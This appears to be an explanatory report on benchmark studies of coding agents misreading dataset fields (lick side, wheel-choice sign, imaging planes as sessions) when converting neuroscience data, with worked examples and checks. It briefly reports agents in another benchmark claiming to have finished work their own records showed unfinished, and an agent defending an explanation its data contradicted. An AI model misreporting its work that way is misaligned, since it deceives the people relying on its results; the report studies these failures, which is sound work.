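# Why coding agents guess what data mean from variable names and skip consistency checks

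## A field named R that holds the instructed side, not the side the mouse licked

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and continues over many steps without a person directing each one. Scientists can ask such an agent to analyse a dataset or convert it to another format. To do this correctly, the agent has to know what each field (a named variable or column) holds. Agents often guess this from the field's name and don't compare their guess with the data, the released code or the paper. The resulting code runs and looks reasonable, but its labels, counts or samples can be wrong.

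One example comes from a dataset called Hasnain2024, in which mice answer by licking to the left or to the right. The recordings come from a Boston University team that wanted to separate the neural activity behind a mental process, such as planning an action, from the activity behind the small movements that tend to go with it. Michael Economo, who led the team, compared those movements to a poker player's "tell" (Markey, *A groundbreaking study explores the interplay of neural dynamics*). In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked coding agents to convert data from eight mouse studies, including this one, into a common format. This work is a benchmark, a standard test that compares the agents' conversions with a reference solution that the researchers wrote by hand for each dataset. For Hasnain2024, the reference solution covers 14 mice, 44 recording sessions and 13,762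 trials (single rounds of the task).

In a similar experiment, described in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, the mouse hears a series of tones, at 12 kHz if it should lick left and at 3 kHz if it should lick right. It then has to wait 1.2 seconds before it licks for water. Every trial therefore has an instructed side. Most trials also have a licked side, which matches the instructed side unless the mouse makes a mistake. If the mouse never licks, there is no licked side.

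The Hasnain2024 files store the instructed side, the outcome and the licks in separate fields of a MATLAB structure. `bp.R` and `bp.L` hold one true-or-false value per trial, `bp.hit` and `bp.miss` hold the outcome, and `bp.ev.lickL` and `bp.ev.lickR` hold the times of individual licks. The agents had to produce the side the mouse licked on each trial. `bp.R` holds the instructed side, which is the correct answer for that trial, although its name suggests the side the mouse licked.

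Zhang and Branson ran Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 three times each on every dataset. Human evaluators then compared the agents' decisions with the reference solution and rated each one as incorrect, concerning, ok, a match or better than the reference. In four of the six runs on Hasnain2024, the agent assumed from the field's name that R held the side the mouse licked, but it holds the instructed side.

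| Run | Fields used | How the agent got the lick direction | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, run 1 | `bp.R`, `bp.L`, `bp.hit`, `bp.miss` | combined instruction with outcome | match |
| Claude Code, run 2 | `bp.R` | copied the field | incorrect |
| Claude Code, run 3 | `bp.R` | copied the field | incorrect |
| Codex, run 1 | `bp.R` | copied the field | incorrect |
| Codex, run 2 | `bp.ev.lickL`, `bp.ev.lickR` | found the first lick after the go cue | match |
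| Codex, run 3 | `bp.R` | copied the field | incorrect |

In Claude Code's second run, the mistake is one line that copies `bp['R']` for the selected trials into a variable called `lick_direction`. The other three wrong runs do much the same in a line or two. Zhang and Branson found that none of the four runs checked the field against the outcomes or the lick times before using it.

It is an easy mistake to make. The request was for a left-or-right label per trial, and here was a field with a fitting name and one value per trial. But there were hints nearby. The structure has other fields with "lick" in their names, which is odd if `R` already records the lick. Every run also had to deliver the trial's outcome as a separate variable, and all six did, so each agent had already worked out which trials the mouse got right. Nor was the task beyond either agent, since each got it right once in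 three attempts with the same model, instructions and files. (Six runs are too few to put a rate on the error.)

### From the instruction to the lick

The correct label needs two facts about each trial, the side the task asked for and whether the mouse chose it. A mouse that licked right did so in one of two ways. Either the task asked for right and the mouse obeyed, or the task asked for left and the mouse went the wrong way:

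licked right = (instructed right and hit) or (instructed left and miss)

The rule for the left is the mirror image:

licked left = (instructed left and hit) or (instructed right and miss)

A trial without a lick satisfies neither rule. Code that computes only the first rule and labels every other trial "left" will mislabel these trials unless it removes them beforehand. Claude Code's first run computed only the first rule and then kept the trials it had judged valid, so its labels also depend on that selection.

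Codex's second run found the side the mouse licked without the instruction. It discarded licks before the go cue (the signal that the mouse may respond) and used the side of the first remaining lick as the label. If no licks remained, it returned no label.

To see what copying `bp.R` does, suppose a mouse does 100 trials, ignoring any without a lick. It is instructed to lick right on half of them and left on the other half, and it licks the correct side 80% of the time for each instruction.

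| Instructed side | Outcome | Trials | Side licked | Label copied from `bp.R` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | hit | 40 | right | right |
| right | miss | 10 | left | right (wrong) |
| left | hit | 40 | left | left |
| left | miss | 10 | right | left (wrong) |

The copied label is wrong on exactly the 20 trials out of 100 on which the mouse made a mistake, a pattern that could be mistaken for noise if someone looked only at the error rate. Counting rights and lefts doesn't reveal the problem, because the mouse licked right on 50 trials (40 correctly and 10 by mistake) and the task also called for right on 50. The counts would differ if the mouse strongly preferred one side.

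### Why the error trials matter so much

Correct trials can't show whether a neuron responds to the instruction or to the choice, because the mouse licks the instructed side. Only error trials can distinguish the two. In the example, the correlation between instructed side and licked side is 0.6, so the two differ on some trials. When the copied label is used as the licked side, the correlation is exactly 1, and a regression with separate terms for instruction and choice has two identical columns and no unique solution.

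*Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* reports the kind of analysis this mistake would spoil, though it uses other recordings. The researchers treated the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, then looked for separate directions that distinguish stimuli, choices and actions. Information about the trial type persisted along the stimulus direction through the delay, while activity along the choice direction ramped up toward the coming lick. Someone who repeated this with an instructed-side label in place of the choice would compare the same two groups of trials twice. The "stimulus" and "choice" directions would then be the same at any given moment, and the analyst might well report that the neurons encode stimulus and choice together.

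Mistaking the instructed side for the licked side would also distort results for single neurons. A neuron that responds only to the tone would seem to predict the lick perfectly, while a neuron that follows the lick would seem to follow it less strongly than it does. In the example, each labelled group is 80% one lick direction and 20% the other, so the difference in the lick neuron's average activity between the groups shrinks to 60% of its true size. This error is especially serious in a dataset designed to separate decisions from movements.

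### The decoder score did not drop

The benchmark had an automatic test that might have caught this. Zhang and Branson trained a decoder, a statistical model that predicts behaviour from neural activity, on each agent's converted data. They compared its balanced accuracy (the share of correct predictions, averaged over the categories) with the reference solution's. The reference reached 0.621 for lick direction, and the table gives each run's results as multiples of the reference's.

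| Run | Lick label | Decoder accuracy | Sessions | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, run 1 | right | 1.105 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| Claude Code, run 2 | wrong | 1.068 | 1.000 | 1.004 |
| Claude Code, run 3 | wrong | 1.043 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Codex, run 1 | wrong | 1.042 | 1.000 | 0.869 |
| Codex, run 2 | right | 0.976 | 0.273 | 0.175 |
| Codex, run 3 | wrong | 1.036 | 1.000 | 0.869 |

All four wrong runs beat the reference by 4 to 7%, and they scored above it on all six variables that the decoder predicted for this dataset. The test only sets a minimum score, 4.5 standard deviations below the reference's average over repeated random splits of the data, so any score above the reference passes. The only decoder check that either agent failed on this dataset was in Codex's second run, which had the lick labels right but had converted only 12 of the 44 sessions.

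The ratios don't show that the wrong label decodes better than the right one. The reference has three categories for lick direction because it gives missing or invalid data their own category. The agents ignored or dropped those trials, and a copied true-or-false field has only two categories. Guessing therefore gives an accuracy of 0.333 on the reference's version of the problem and 0.5 on the agents' version. The wrong runs' accuracies work out to about 0.64 to 0.66, and the two correct runs' to about 0.69 and 0.61. All of these are smaller improvements over 0.5 than the reference's 0.621 is over 0.333. The ratios can't isolate the effect of the labelling error because they also reflect the different number of categories and, for Codex's second run, a much smaller dataset.

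Later runs are weak evidence that the categories matter. Zhang and Branson rewrote their instructions to define some outputs more explicitly, including categories for missing values, and newer agents then scored between 0.899 and 1.029 times the reference on lick direction. But the models had also changed, and four of those six runs again covered only 12 sessions, so the lower scores have several possible causes.

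Even a cleaner comparison would have been a weak test of what this label means, because a decoder score only measures how well neural activity predicts the label. The animal perceives the instructed side and chooses it on most trials, so neural activity carries plenty of information about that side.

The wrong label's effect on the score depends on what the recorded neurons encode. Suppose they encode only the lick, and a decoder identifies it on 90% of trials, equally often on hits and misses. With the 20% error rate from the example, that decoder agrees with the instructed side on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of trials, so the wrong label lowers the score by 16 points. If the neurons instead encode only the instruction, and the decoder identifies it equally well, the wrong label scores 90% and the right one 74%. Real recordings can contain both signals, so the wrong label could raise or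 lower the score. Swapping left and right in the labels, the error in another of the benchmark's datasets, would not change the score.

The agents' prompt included the line "High accuracy is an indicator that data conversion has been done correctly," which encouraged them to trust this number. It also warned that accuracy below 1.5 times chance might point to a bug. With two categories, that threshold is 0.75, and none of the six runs reached it on the benchmark's scoring. An agent that took the warning seriously would have had a reason to recheck its lick labels, but the warning applied equally to the correct and incorrect runs.

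The benchmark's other automatic measures were even less likely to reveal this error, because the numbers of sessions, trials, mice and neurons and the typical trial length are the same whether the label records the instructed side or the side the mouse licked. People found the error by reading the code.

### A check that takes a few lines

The files held everything an agent needed to test its reading of `bp.R`. Take only the trials marked as misses, find the side of the first lick after the go cue, and compare it with the field:

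```
miss = bp["miss"]
agreement = mean(first_lick_was_right[miss] == bp["R"][miss])
# near 1: R is the licked side
# near 0: R is the instructed side
```

Here `first_lick_was_right` comes from the lick times, as in Codex's second run. The comparison is restricted to misses because on hits both readings of `bp.R` predict that it will agree with `first_lick_was_right`. Over all trials in the example, the two would agree 80% of the time, and a hurried analyst could conclude that `bp.R` holds the licked side and that lick detection is somewhat noisy.

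Trials without any lick offer a second test. If `bp.R` and `bp.L` recorded licks, both should be false on those trials. If either is true, that field must mean something else.

The prompt did include instructions to run sanity checks and to confirm that the data, the code and the paper agreed. One step was to reload the original files, independently of the conversion code, and confirm that the values matched. This check can't catch the error if the agent reloads `bp.R`, because the copy matches the original, so the comparison has to involve a second field.

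Another suggested step, meant for variables with low accuracy, was to check three specific trials against the raw data. An agent that compared those trials with the lick times could still easily miss the problem. At a 20% error rate, three trials picked at random include no errors about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), and the wrong label then matches the licks in all three.

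## A choice field in which +1 means left

The mice in the Zhang2025 dataset answer by turning a small wheel. The recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trains mice on one standard decision task so that laboratories can compare results. Zhang and Branson named the dataset after a 2025 decoding study led by Yizi Zhang, who is not the Zhang who co-wrote the benchmark. Their reference solution covers 135 mice, 441 sessions and 188,740 trials.

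According to the International Brain Laboratory's *Computing the stimulus position using the wheel*, a striped patch appears 35 degrees to the left or right of the centre of a screen, and the mouse gets a reward if it turns the wheel to bring the patch to the middle. If it moves the patch 35 degrees the wrong way, it hears white noise and the trial counts as an error. A mouse that moves a patch from the left to the middle has in effect reported "left".

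The agents had to label each trial 0 for a left choice or 1 for a right choice. The source field, `trials.choice`, holds +1 for a left choice, −1 for a right choice and 0 if the mouse did not respond. Most people would guess that −1 means left, because left is negative on a number line.

| Runs | −1 became | +1 became | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, runs 1 to 3 | left | right | incorrect |
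| Codex, runs 1 to 3 | right | left | match |

The Codex runs found the convention in the source code of ibllib, the laboratory's software library. The Claude Code runs assumed the usual convention, in which +1 means right. In the third run, Claude Code wrote this assumption in a comment, "Choice: -1 (left) -> 0, 1 (right) -> 1". The next line of code adds 1 to the field and halves the result, as the comment describes, so a reviewer who compared only the comment and the code would find nothing wrong.

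With the lick-direction field, each agent got one run right. Here Claude Code made the same mistake three times, so a majority vote over its runs would have kept the flipped labels. Comparing Claude Code's output with Codex's would have exposed the disagreement. (The split between the agents could still be luck. If three errors fall at random among six runs, all three land on the same agent one time in ten.)

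### Why the sign runs backwards

The sign of the choice field gives the direction in which the mouse turned the wheel. According to *ibllib.io.extractors.training_trials*, a page of the library's documentation, −1 means a counter-clockwise turn and +1 means a clockwise turn. A patch on the right has to move left to reach the centre, and a counter-clockwise turn moves it left, so a correct "right" response is recorded as −1.

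Other quantities in the same data have the opposite sign. On correct trials they look like this:

| Quantity | Patch on the left | Patch on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position on the screen | −35° | +35° |
| Signed contrast | negative | positive |
| Wheel turn | clockwise | counter-clockwise |
| Change in wheel position | negative | positive |
| `choice` | +1 | −1 |

Signed contrast is the visibility of the patch, with a sign that shows which side it is on. The figures in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* also use negative contrasts for stimuli on the left. An agent could have learned that rule from the stimulus and wrongly applied it to the choice, or it could have assumed that negative means left because negative numbers are on the left of a number line.

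Someone who looks up the field can still misread it. The *ibllib.io.extractors.training_trials* page correctly describes −1 as a turn "towards the left", but a hurried reader could take this to mean a left choice. The formula below the description shows that, on a correct trial, `choice` is minus the sign of the patch's position, so a patch at +35°, on the right, gives −1. The International Brain Laboratory's code for assessing a mouse's training is clearer because it counts rightward choices as the trials where `choice == -1`.

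This kind of field confuses people too. In *Question about Steinmetz data*, a thread on the neuroscience forum Neurostars, a team asked about a `response` field from another experiment in which mice turn a wheel. The correct response was −1 when the stimulus on the right had the higher contrast. The team first thought that the sign described the wheel's rotation, and decided only after "lots of argument" that it described the side of the stronger stimulus. Another user suggested comparing the sign of the response with the left contrast minus the right contrast. This was a forum question, not an error in a published result, and we can't tell from one thread how common the confusion is. But the team did compare the field with the stimuli, which is how it noticed that something was odd.

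### The name was accurate

Zhang and Branson sorted the agents' mistakes into categories. An assumption error (ASSUME in their paper) is a false belief about the data that the agent didn't check against the raw data, the metadata or the analysis code. For example, the agent may default to a common convention that the dataset doesn't follow. A naming error (VARNAME) is an assumption error caused by a confusing or ambiguous name. They classed the flipped choices as an assumption error only.

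That seems right, because `choice` does hold the mouse's choice. Claude Code identified the field correctly but guessed wrong about which number meant which side. A warning to distrust ambiguous names might have helped with `bp.R` but probably not here. Renaming the field would help only if the new name included the coding, as `choice_left_positive` would. Storing the words "left" and "right" instead of numbers would remove the problem.

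The benchmark's output format requires a list called `output_values`, which names every value of every output. An agent that believes −1 means left will label that value "left" in the list, even though the mouse chose right on those trials, and the next person to use the converted file will read the wrong label as documentation.

### Swapping both labels leaves the score alone

Suppose a mouse makes 120 left choices and 80 right choices, and a decoder predicts them from neural activity with these results:

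| | Decoder predicts left | Decoder predicts right |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled left** | 84 | 36 |
| **Labelled right** | 32 | 48 |

The decoder gets 84 of the 120 left choices right (70%) and 48 of the 80 right choices (60%), so its balanced accuracy is:

(84/120 + 48/80) / 2 = 0.65

Now swap every label and train the decoder again. The 120 trials in the top row become "right" trials, and the decoder learns to predict "right" for the activity that it used to call "left". It still gets 84 of those 120 and 48 of the other 80, so the calculation becomes:

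(48/80 + 84/120) / 2 = 0.65

The benchmark's decoder can fit the original and swapped labels equally well because it is linear and its training loss counts each category equally. Exchanging the weights for "left" and "right" turns a solution for one set of labels into an equally good solution for the other. Randomness in training could still cause small differences.

The score would fall to 0.35 in this example if the decoder were trained on the correct labels and tested on the swapped ones, because every correct prediction would count as wrong. But in the benchmark, the training and test trials both came from the agent's conversion, so they shared the mistake.

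As with `bp.R`, the other automatic checks could not reveal the error. When the benchmark matches an agent's variables to the reference's, it sorts the shares of trials in each category before comparing them, so a split of 60% left and 40% right looks identical to one of 40% left and 60% right.

However, swapping the labels reverses any result that depends on the direction of the choice. The mouse in the example chose left on 60% of trials, but with swapped labels it appears to favor the right. Suppose a neuron in the left hemisphere fires 12 times a second before right choices and 8 times a second before left choices, so it prefers the side opposite its hemisphere. With swapped labels, it appears to prefer the same side as its hemisphere. The difference is still 4 spikes a second, so an analyst would correctly measure how strongly the neuron's activity depends on choice but get backwards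 which side the hemisphere prefers.

This error is also easier to repair than the one with `bp.R`, where nobody can tell from the copied label alone which trials are wrong. The flip mislabels every choice, so anyone who learns of it can fix the column by swapping 0 and 1. The flip is riskier if people combine datasets before noticing it. A common format is meant to let people analyse several experiments together, and the combined data would then label the same behaviour "right" in the flipped experiment and "left" in another.

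### The lower scores had another cause

Claude Code's runs did score worse on choice, reaching 0.911 to 0.935 times the reference's balanced accuracy, while Codex's runs reached 1.010 to 1.013 times. The reference scored 0.614, so Claude Code's runs, which had flipped labels, scored about 0.56 to 0.57. Across the four variables the decoder predicted, Claude Code's runs passed 1 of 12 accuracy checks and Codex's passed all 12. Someone comparing these scores with the human ratings could easily conclude that the decoder's accuracy had revealed the flipped labels.

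Swapping left and right can't lower the score, so the swap didn't cause the low score on choice. Claude Code's runs also scored below the reference on the other three variables, which a mistake in the choice column doesn't explain. Their score on one of these, the prior (which side the mouse should expect the patch to appear on), was even lower than their score on choice.

The number of neurons is a much better explanation. Claude Code's runs kept about 1,400 neurons per session, compared with 164 in the reference, presumably because they didn't filter out poor-quality signals as the reference does. The decoder learns a separate set of weights for every neuron, so it had to fit many more weights in these runs without any more trials. Noisy signals would make the fitting even harder.

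Later runs with GPT-5.6 and revised instructions come closer to a controlled comparison, because the neuron count varied while the model and the instructions stayed the same. All figures are multiples of the reference's:

| Run | Neurons | Choice accuracy | Prior accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6), run 1 | 7.387 | 0.911 | 0.903 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6), run 2 | 6.677 | 0.916 | 0.892 |
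| Claude Code (Opus 4.6), run 3 | 8.224 | 0.935 | 0.876 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6), run 1 | 8.283 | 0.906 | 0.887 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6), run 2 | 1.009 | 1.011 | 1.012 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6), run 3 | 8.283 | 0.917 | 0.905 |

The two GPT-5.6 runs with the extra neurons lost about a tenth of their accuracy on both variables, and the run without them lost none. The pattern closely matches Claude Code's, though there were only three runs.

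If Claude Code had investigated its low score and removed the extra neurons, the score would probably have recovered, but left and right would still have been swapped. The agent would then have had less reason to keep looking for errors.

### Checking the choice against the reward

The data contain enough to settle the coding. A mouse gets a reward only when it chooses the side with the patch, so on rewarded trials the side of the patch is also the side of the choice:

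```
rewarded = trials["feedbackType"] == 1
patch_left = trials["contrastLeft"] > 0
patch_right = trials["contrastRight"] > 0

np.unique(trials["choice"][rewarded & patch_left])   # expect [1]
np.unique(trials["choice"][rewarded & patch_right])  # expect [-1]
```

The first result should contain only the code for a left choice, and the second only the code for a right choice. If either contains both −1 and +1, the analyst has misunderstood at least one of the fields. The test leaves out zero-contrast trials, where the patch is invisible, and selecting rewarded trials also removes those where the mouse did not respond.

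The check relies on the meanings of three other fields, so those need confirming first. In the International Brain Laboratory's wheel tutorial, an empty `contrastLeft` means that the patch appeared on the right. The *ibllib.io.extractors.training_trials* page defines a `feedbackType` of +1 as a reward and −1 as an error or a missing response. An analyst who had these codes backwards would select the error trials, on which the mouse chose the side without the patch. The check would then return −1 for left and +1 for right, and so appear to confirm the false assumption.

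An analyst can test the coding without `feedbackType` by looking at the easiest trials. Under the International Brain Laboratory's training criteria, a mouse has to get more than 90% of high-contrast trials right before it moves on to the recording equipment. Its choices on those trials should nearly always match the side of the patch if the coding is correct, but with Claude Code's coding it would seem to pick the wrong side about nine times out of ten.

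## Imaging planes counted as sessions, although the agents had noted the difference

In the Allen2P dataset all six runs made the same mistake, and every agent had described the data correctly in its own notes.

The recordings come from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection from the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Mice watch a series of images and lick when the image changes, while a two-photon microscope records the neurons in a thin slice of the brain, called an imaging plane. Some of the institute's microscopes record one plane per session, and others record up to eight at once.

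The institute stores each plane in its own file with its own `ophys_experiment_id`. Planes from the same recording share an `ophys_session_id`. So an "experiment" here means one plane, and a session can contain eight experiments with the same mouse, images and licks.

The agents had to produce a list of sessions. The reference solution by Zhang and Branson groups the files by `ophys_session_id`, stacks the neurons from all the planes and keeps one copy of the behaviour. All six runs instead looped over the table's rows and made one session per `ophys_experiment_id`. Codex stored each row's experiment id in a record named `SessionPreview`, `SessionInfo` or `SessionMeta`, depending on the run.

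Zhang and Branson classed this as both a naming error and an assumption error. The two ids are interchangeable in many datasets, so the name makes it easy to assume they are here too, and language models rely heavily on names. But the agents had also seen the institute's tutorial code and still assumed the common case. Comparing Claude Code with Codex would have exposed the flipped wheel choices but not this error, because all six runs agreed.

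### What splitting a session does

Suppose a mouse does 300 trials while the microscope records eight planes with 40 neurons each.

| | Grouped by session id | One session per experiment id |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 | 8 |
| Trials | 300 | 2,400 |
| Neurons per session | 320 | 40 |
| Neurons in total | 320 | 320 |
| Copies of the licks and running speed | 1 | 8 |
| Pairs of neurons in the same session | 51,040 | 6,240 |

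The last row shows the biggest scientific loss. Recording eight planes at once lets researchers study how neurons in different planes vary together, but splitting the planes into separate sessions removes every pair of neurons from different planes. Nothing in the converted file indicates that the eight sessions were recorded simultaneously.

The extra trials are copies, so they add no information about behaviour, but a statistical test will treat them as new evidence. If the mouse responds correctly on 60% of trials, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points with 300 trials and 1.0 with 2,400. Averages over sessions also shift. If the mouse is correct on 90% of trials in a single-plane session and 60% in an eight-plane session, the average is 75%, but after the split the second session counts eight times and the average drops to 63%.

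Copies can also leak from training data into test data. The benchmark randomly assigns 70% of trials to training. The chance that all eight copies of a trial end up in the same set is 0.7⁸ + 0.3⁸, or about 6%, so about 94% of the trials in this session would have copies in both. The benchmark's linear decoder probably gains little from this, because each plane has different neurons. A more flexible model that could recognise a trial from running speed might gain a lot.

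### The session count was wrong in the other direction

Five of the six runs had fewer sessions than the 236 in the reference, although splitting sessions should produce more. Claude Code's three runs had 202 each, and two of Codex's had 199.

Those five runs also had about 30% fewer neurons than the reference, so they had left out whole recordings. Claude Code's second run kept only rows where `passive` was false, which dropped the sessions in which the mouse sees the images without doing the task. The other four runs probably did something similar. Codex's first run, which counted planes as sessions but didn't lose these recordings, had 281 sessions and 18% more trials than the reference, but only 1% more neurons.

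All six runs failed the benchmark's check on the number of sessions, which allows a 10% difference. But anyone who saw 202 sessions instead of 236 would look for missing recordings, not duplicates. With just two more eight-plane sessions of the kind the agents kept, Claude Code's runs would have passed the check, with 218 sessions against the reference's 238.

### Correct notes and a long list of checks

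In early tests, Zhang and Branson saw agents guess what fields meant from their names and skip basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. So they wrote a long prompt that divided the work into 14 steps. The agents had to keep a notes file, record the number of sessions, and fill in a table of disagreements between the code, the data and the paper. They also had to resolve every disagreement before planning the conversion, and compare the totals with the paper again afterwards.

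All six agents wrote in those notes that experiments and sessions are different. Codex's third run also loaded both ids into its `SessionMeta` record, but it never used the session id to combine the planes.

The template for the notes may partly explain the error. Its table for mapping source fields to the output has rows for the decoder's inputs and outputs, but none for how to form a session. An agent could fill in the whole table correctly without deciding which id to loop over.

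Spot checks against the original files could not catch the copied `bp.R`, and they could not have helped much here either. Each converted session came from one original file, which holds one plane, so the values match exactly. The neural and behavioural data also have the same number of trials because both come from that file.

Similarly, *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes builders that claimed to have finished work when their own records showed they had not.

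### Did the agents lack the knowledge?

An agent could correctly note the difference between planes and sessions and still write wrong code because it didn't really understand the difference, lost track of it during a long run, or wrote only checks that already assumed one file per session.

The agents' notes make it unlikely that they simply didn't know the difference between planes and sessions. But an agent might be able to repeat the definition of a session without seeing that the definition determines the shape of the output.

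*Position* (Eulig, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports something similar in physics. Eulig gave agents a simulator of a light detector in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Of the 28 runs, 20 used Opus 4.6, the model Claude Code ran on for the Allen data, and eight used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first, because a muon's light has a sharp leading edge. When Eulig supplied this measure, all five Opus agents used it correctly. Five others got only the open question, and none settled on this measure. Another five had to follow a fixed procedure of planning, plotting and challenging their conclusions. Two of these correctly explained that muons also produce stray light that arrives late, which implies that a narrow time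 window should work, but neither chose one.

So an agent can know the relevant fact and be able to do the work, yet fail to apply the fact to the work. This is the best parallel to the Allen case, though it comes from two runs.

Missing knowledge does cause plenty of failures elsewhere. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, had agents repair scientific software in 119 tasks, then sorted the failed attempts by hand into four types:

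| Main cause of failure | GPT-5.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing scientific knowledge | 18 | 24 |
| Misguided exploration or surface-level repair | 13 | 2 |
| Repair didn't cover the whole system | 21 | 21 |
| Principle not extended to new cases | 19 | 11 |
| **Total** | **71** | **58** |

(Opus 5 had four further failures for technical reasons.) A surface-level repair fixes the visible symptom without tracing it to an independent source of truth. An agent that trusts a field's name makes a similar mistake. By this count, surface-level repairs are a real problem for GPT-5.6 but rare for Opus 5. However, each failure has only one label, so when an agent lacked knowledge and also stopped looking too early, only one of those causes is counted.

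If missing knowledge were the main problem, supplying it should help. Xu and colleagues gave agents scientific explanations, equations and expert guidance on 91 tasks. With this information, the number of tasks fully solved fell from 33 to 29 for GPT-5.6 and rose from 15 to 21 for DeepSeek-V4-flash, a weaker model. Neither change is strong evidence of an effect. GPT-5.6 solved eight tasks only with the information and twelve only without it, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about half the time. Still, the result fits the Allen case, where the agents had the right information and didn't use it.

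### Did they lose track of it?

The runs were long enough that the agents could plausibly have noted the difference and never gone back to their notes. Across the eight datasets, the median run took 180 steps for Claude Code and 340 for Codex, and the agents were supposed to explore the data long before they wrote the conversion script.

However, the record that Codex's third run used to build the output included the session id. The id was therefore available to the agent when it wrote the loop, though the agent may not have remembered what it was for.

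One of Eulig's runs is also hard to explain by forgetting. The instructions contained a false hint that electrons would have the larger share of early photons. The agent measured the shares at 10 metres, found 0.365 for muons and 0.170 for electrons, and correctly rejected the hint. It then recommended using the spread of arrival times instead, and claimed that a muon's geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons at that distance, so the measure barely distinguished them there.

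This was a small task with at most six simulations, and the agent had used the same results to reject the hint, but it didn't check its own claim against them. In seven of the 28 runs, Eulig found that the result held up but the agent's own data contradicted its explanation. In the Allen case, by contrast, the agents' written description was right and the code was wrong.

### Did the checks share the mistake?

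The spot checks on the Allen files clearly did, because they took for granted that one file makes one session.

Agents can carry an assumption into a check that looks thorough. Eulig's fixed procedure required them to try several values for any adjustable setting, but four of the five Opus agents tried only time windows of 5 nanoseconds or more. The signal is strongest between 0.5 and 2 nanoseconds, so they found weak results and dropped the measure.

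The procedure also included writing a section on what could be wrong. None of the five Opus agents given the procedure defended a false explanation, compared with three of the five given only the open question. But both Gemini agents that followed the procedure defended one. There are too few runs to tell whether the procedure helps, but it doesn't always prevent agents from defending a false explanation.

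Visible tests can mislead in the same way. On Xu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 averaged 98% on the tests it could see and 76% on hidden tests, which varied the conditions to check whether the repair was scientifically right. It passed every hidden test on only 40% of tasks.

Eulig's suggested remedy is to turn the agent's belief into a prediction about a case it hasn't used, and then look. Together with a second check that recomputes a known good measure, this flagged all seven false explanations. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the runs, though, so we don't know how many new errors they would catch. For the Allen data, the belief is that each experiment is its own session. It predicts that no two experiments share a session id:

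```
planes = table.groupby("ophys_session_id")["ophys_experiment_id"].nunique()
planes.max()   # 1 if every experiment is its own session
```

Any result above 1 shows that the belief is wrong. An agent could also check whether any two converted sessions have identical running speeds, which would reveal the duplicates even without the ids.

A shared assumption explains why the checks missed the error, but not why the agents made it. To find out, someone could ask the agent what counts as a session just before it writes the loop, changing nothing else. A wrong answer would suggest poor understanding. If the answer is right and the code then improves, the agent had probably lost track of the difference. If the answer is right and the code is still wrong, neither explanation works well. The agent may have thought that one plane per session was good enough for training a decoder, which does run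 without errors on the split data.

### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 mostly got it right

Zhang and Branson's later runs used newer models and revised instructions, and judge agents (agents asked to rate other agents' work) rated them instead of people. The totals still give a good idea of what happened. The counts below come from the published ratios, so the larger ones are approximate.

| Run | Sessions | Trials | Mice | Neurons |
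|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 236 | 71,200 | 37 | 41,400 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4), runs 2 and 3 | 199 | 51,100 | 38 | 29,200 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6), run 3 | 199 | 48,900 | 38 | 29,200 |
| Claude Code (Opus 5), run 2 | 171 | 44,000 | 38 | 29,200 |
| Claude Code (Opus 5), runs 1 and 3 | 165 | 42,400 | 37 | 28,800 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6), runs 1 and 2 | 165 | 42,500 | 37 | 28,800 |

Opus 5's second run has the same number of mice as the two older Codex runs and almost exactly the same number of neurons, but the older runs have 28 more sessions. Counting each plane as a separate session would add exactly 28 if four sessions had eight planes each. The older runs also have about 7,100 more trials, or 254 for each extra session, which is close to the Opus 5 run's average of 257 trials per session. Opus 5 very probably combined the planes.

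The same reasoning suggests that five of the six newer runs combined the imaging planes, and that GPT-5.6's third run repeated the error of counting them as sessions. Some other difference in how the agents selected sessions could also explain the totals, but only if it produced the same pattern.

The improvement doesn't show why the older agents failed. The revised instructions included a new sentence, "Your code must implement the decisions as you describe them," which addresses this gap, so the improvement could come from either that sentence or the newer models. Run length doesn't explain it well. The median Codex run fell from 340 steps to 160, but Claude Code's rose slightly, from 180 to 200, and all three of its runs appear to have combined the planes.

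An agent may also notice a mismatch and not fix it. On another of the benchmark's datasets, Sosa2024, an Opus 5 run stopped during the full conversion because the agent's own consistency check failed. The agent found the cause but ended the session without fixing the code or delivering any converted data.

On the Allen data, combining the planes made the session count look worse. The newer runs still left out about 30% of the neurons, and they no longer had duplicate sessions to raise the count. Their session counts fell from around 200 to between 165 and 171, further from the reference's 236. Of the six runs, GPT-5.6's third, which apparently still split the planes, came closest to the reference.

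## A survey income variable whose missing-value code the paper does not mention

In the three neuroscience cases, the agents had the information they needed to get the labels and sessions right. A social science case is harder to judge because many of the runs didn't have a file that contained part of the answer.

*Does Immigration Undermine Public Support for Social Policy?* (Brady and Finnigan, 2014) compares three measures of immigration with six attitudes toward the welfare state, using the 1996 and 2006 rounds of the multi-country International Social Survey Programme. In a later "many-analyst" study of the same question, 73 research teams tested one hypothesis on the same data and got effects from strongly negative to strongly positive.

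In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the problem to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. In one experiment, each agent designed its own analysis 20 times. As with the human teams, most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero. In a second experiment, the agents had to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's tables, with varying amounts of information about how the pair had calculated them.

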